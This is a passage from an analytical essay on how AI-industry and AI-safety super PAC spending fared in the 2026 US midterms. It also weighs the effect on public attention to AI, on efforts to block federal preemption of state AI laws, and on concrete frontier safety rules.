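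Results for the groups that wanted regulation depended on the candidate's party. Gage names four Democrats and five Republicans backed by Public First. All the Democrats won, and four of the Republicans lost. All ten candidates opposed by Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together lost, including the Ohio senator Jon Husted, whom both groups opposed.

Democrats also gained more than 40 House seats that night. Gage's account names 24 general-election candidates whom AI groups either supported or opposed. Every Democrat among them won except Jimmy Gomez in California, and every Republican lost except Pete Ricketts, who held his Senate seat in Nebraska, so party alone would have been enough to predict 22 of the 24 results. In one Florida district, the industry's network backed the Democrat and Public First backed the Republican, and the Democrat won.

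The results are therefore almost no evidence that AI money on either side decided these races. They are better evidence that such money could not overcome a national swing. Nobody has published a careful estimate of the money's effect, which would require comparing similar districts with and without the advertising.

Overall win rates are even less useful. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (Molly White, 2026) describes how super PACs give small sums to candidates who are certain to win and then advertise those wins. The main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which it backed a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Reports of heavy losses can also mislead. In White's tally of competitive races called by the morning after the election, crypto and AI groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio.

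The AI industry changed its tactics before the vote. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. Its leaders say they were saving money for 2028, but they may instead have concluded that open support from an AI group hurt a candidate. According to Stan, Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

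### A place on the agenda

The clearest gain for safety advocates has been getting politicians to discuss AI. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies accountable. It found only two such advertisements that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 through 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, but the increase would still be large after a generous allowance for bias.

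Most of those advertisements tied technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, and only some warned about the dangers of AI itself. Blue Rose Research found that AI's importance to voters had risen more than that of any other issue it measured, but by June it still ranked only 29th of 39.

Some of the new attention has gone to people who understand frontier AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, won a House seat with Public First's support. From January he can question officials and draft federal amendments, which is more useful to safety advocates than more advertising about electricity bills would be.

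It is uncertain how much of the public attention to AI the advocates caused. Data centers appeared in people's towns, a model's strong hacking abilities alarmed the government, and Leading the Future gave the public a well-funded villain. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes key Democratic victories partly to opposition to data centers. Advocates had arguments and candidates ready, but the attention would probably have come anyway.

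### Blocking preemption

A wide coalition has been most effective at stopping Congress from overriding state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on these laws in July 2025, but the Brennan Center reported that its backers had signaled they would try again. In June 2026 the campaign group Demand Progress warned of another attempt by Trump and congressional leaders, according to Radio Free (2026), but by early December Congress had still not passed a law overriding state AI laws.

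This is what Leicht's argument predicts, and the wider coalition deserves much of the credit. But a federal bill is much easier to stop than to pass. The 2026 campaign cannot explain the 99 to 1 vote, which came a month before Leading the Future existed and more than a year before the midterms. State officials of both parties were defending their own powers and would have opposed the moratorium even if the public had never heard of it.

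The victory is also limited to Congress. An angry public can make senators nervous about a vote, but it has much less effect on a lawsuit like the one against Colorado.

### Writing precise rules

Advocates have made the least progress in turning attention into specific safety requirements. Congress has not passed a statute on frontier AI. The California and New York laws came before nearly all of the election spending and mainly require disclosure. Illinois's later audit requirement is the best support for the claim that a wider conflict produced a stronger rule, but there is no direct evidence that the campaign persuaded the state's legislators.

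California's experience mostly supports Leicht, since the governor vetoed the controversial SB 1047 and signed a narrower bill a year later. But the controversy may have convinced him that he needed to sign something, in which case the failed public fight helped bring about the quieter bargain. New York's law gives less support to the case for publicity. Leading the Future was attacking its author on television at the time, but the publicity did not stop the governor's amendments from bringing the law close to California's.

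Neither strategy produced the strictest federal controls of 2026, the summer restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Safety advocates did not write those rules, though they had warned about dangerous abilities for years and may have influenced officials' thinking.

Companies have changed what they say about regulation more than how they build models. After Bores lost, Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto said the group would support candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails", a phrase that commits it to very little. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its leaked bill after critics objected. There is no good evidence that the election campaign led any company to add a safety test or postpone a release.

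So far the wider conflict has given safety advocates a hearing and helped them stop a law they opposed, but it has not given them the rules they want. That could change after January, when Democrats take control of Congress. If one of the three proposals becomes law with its testing requirements intact, Leicht will have been too pessimistic about public fights. His warning will look right if Congress instead limits data centers and leaves testing to the same closed group of officials.
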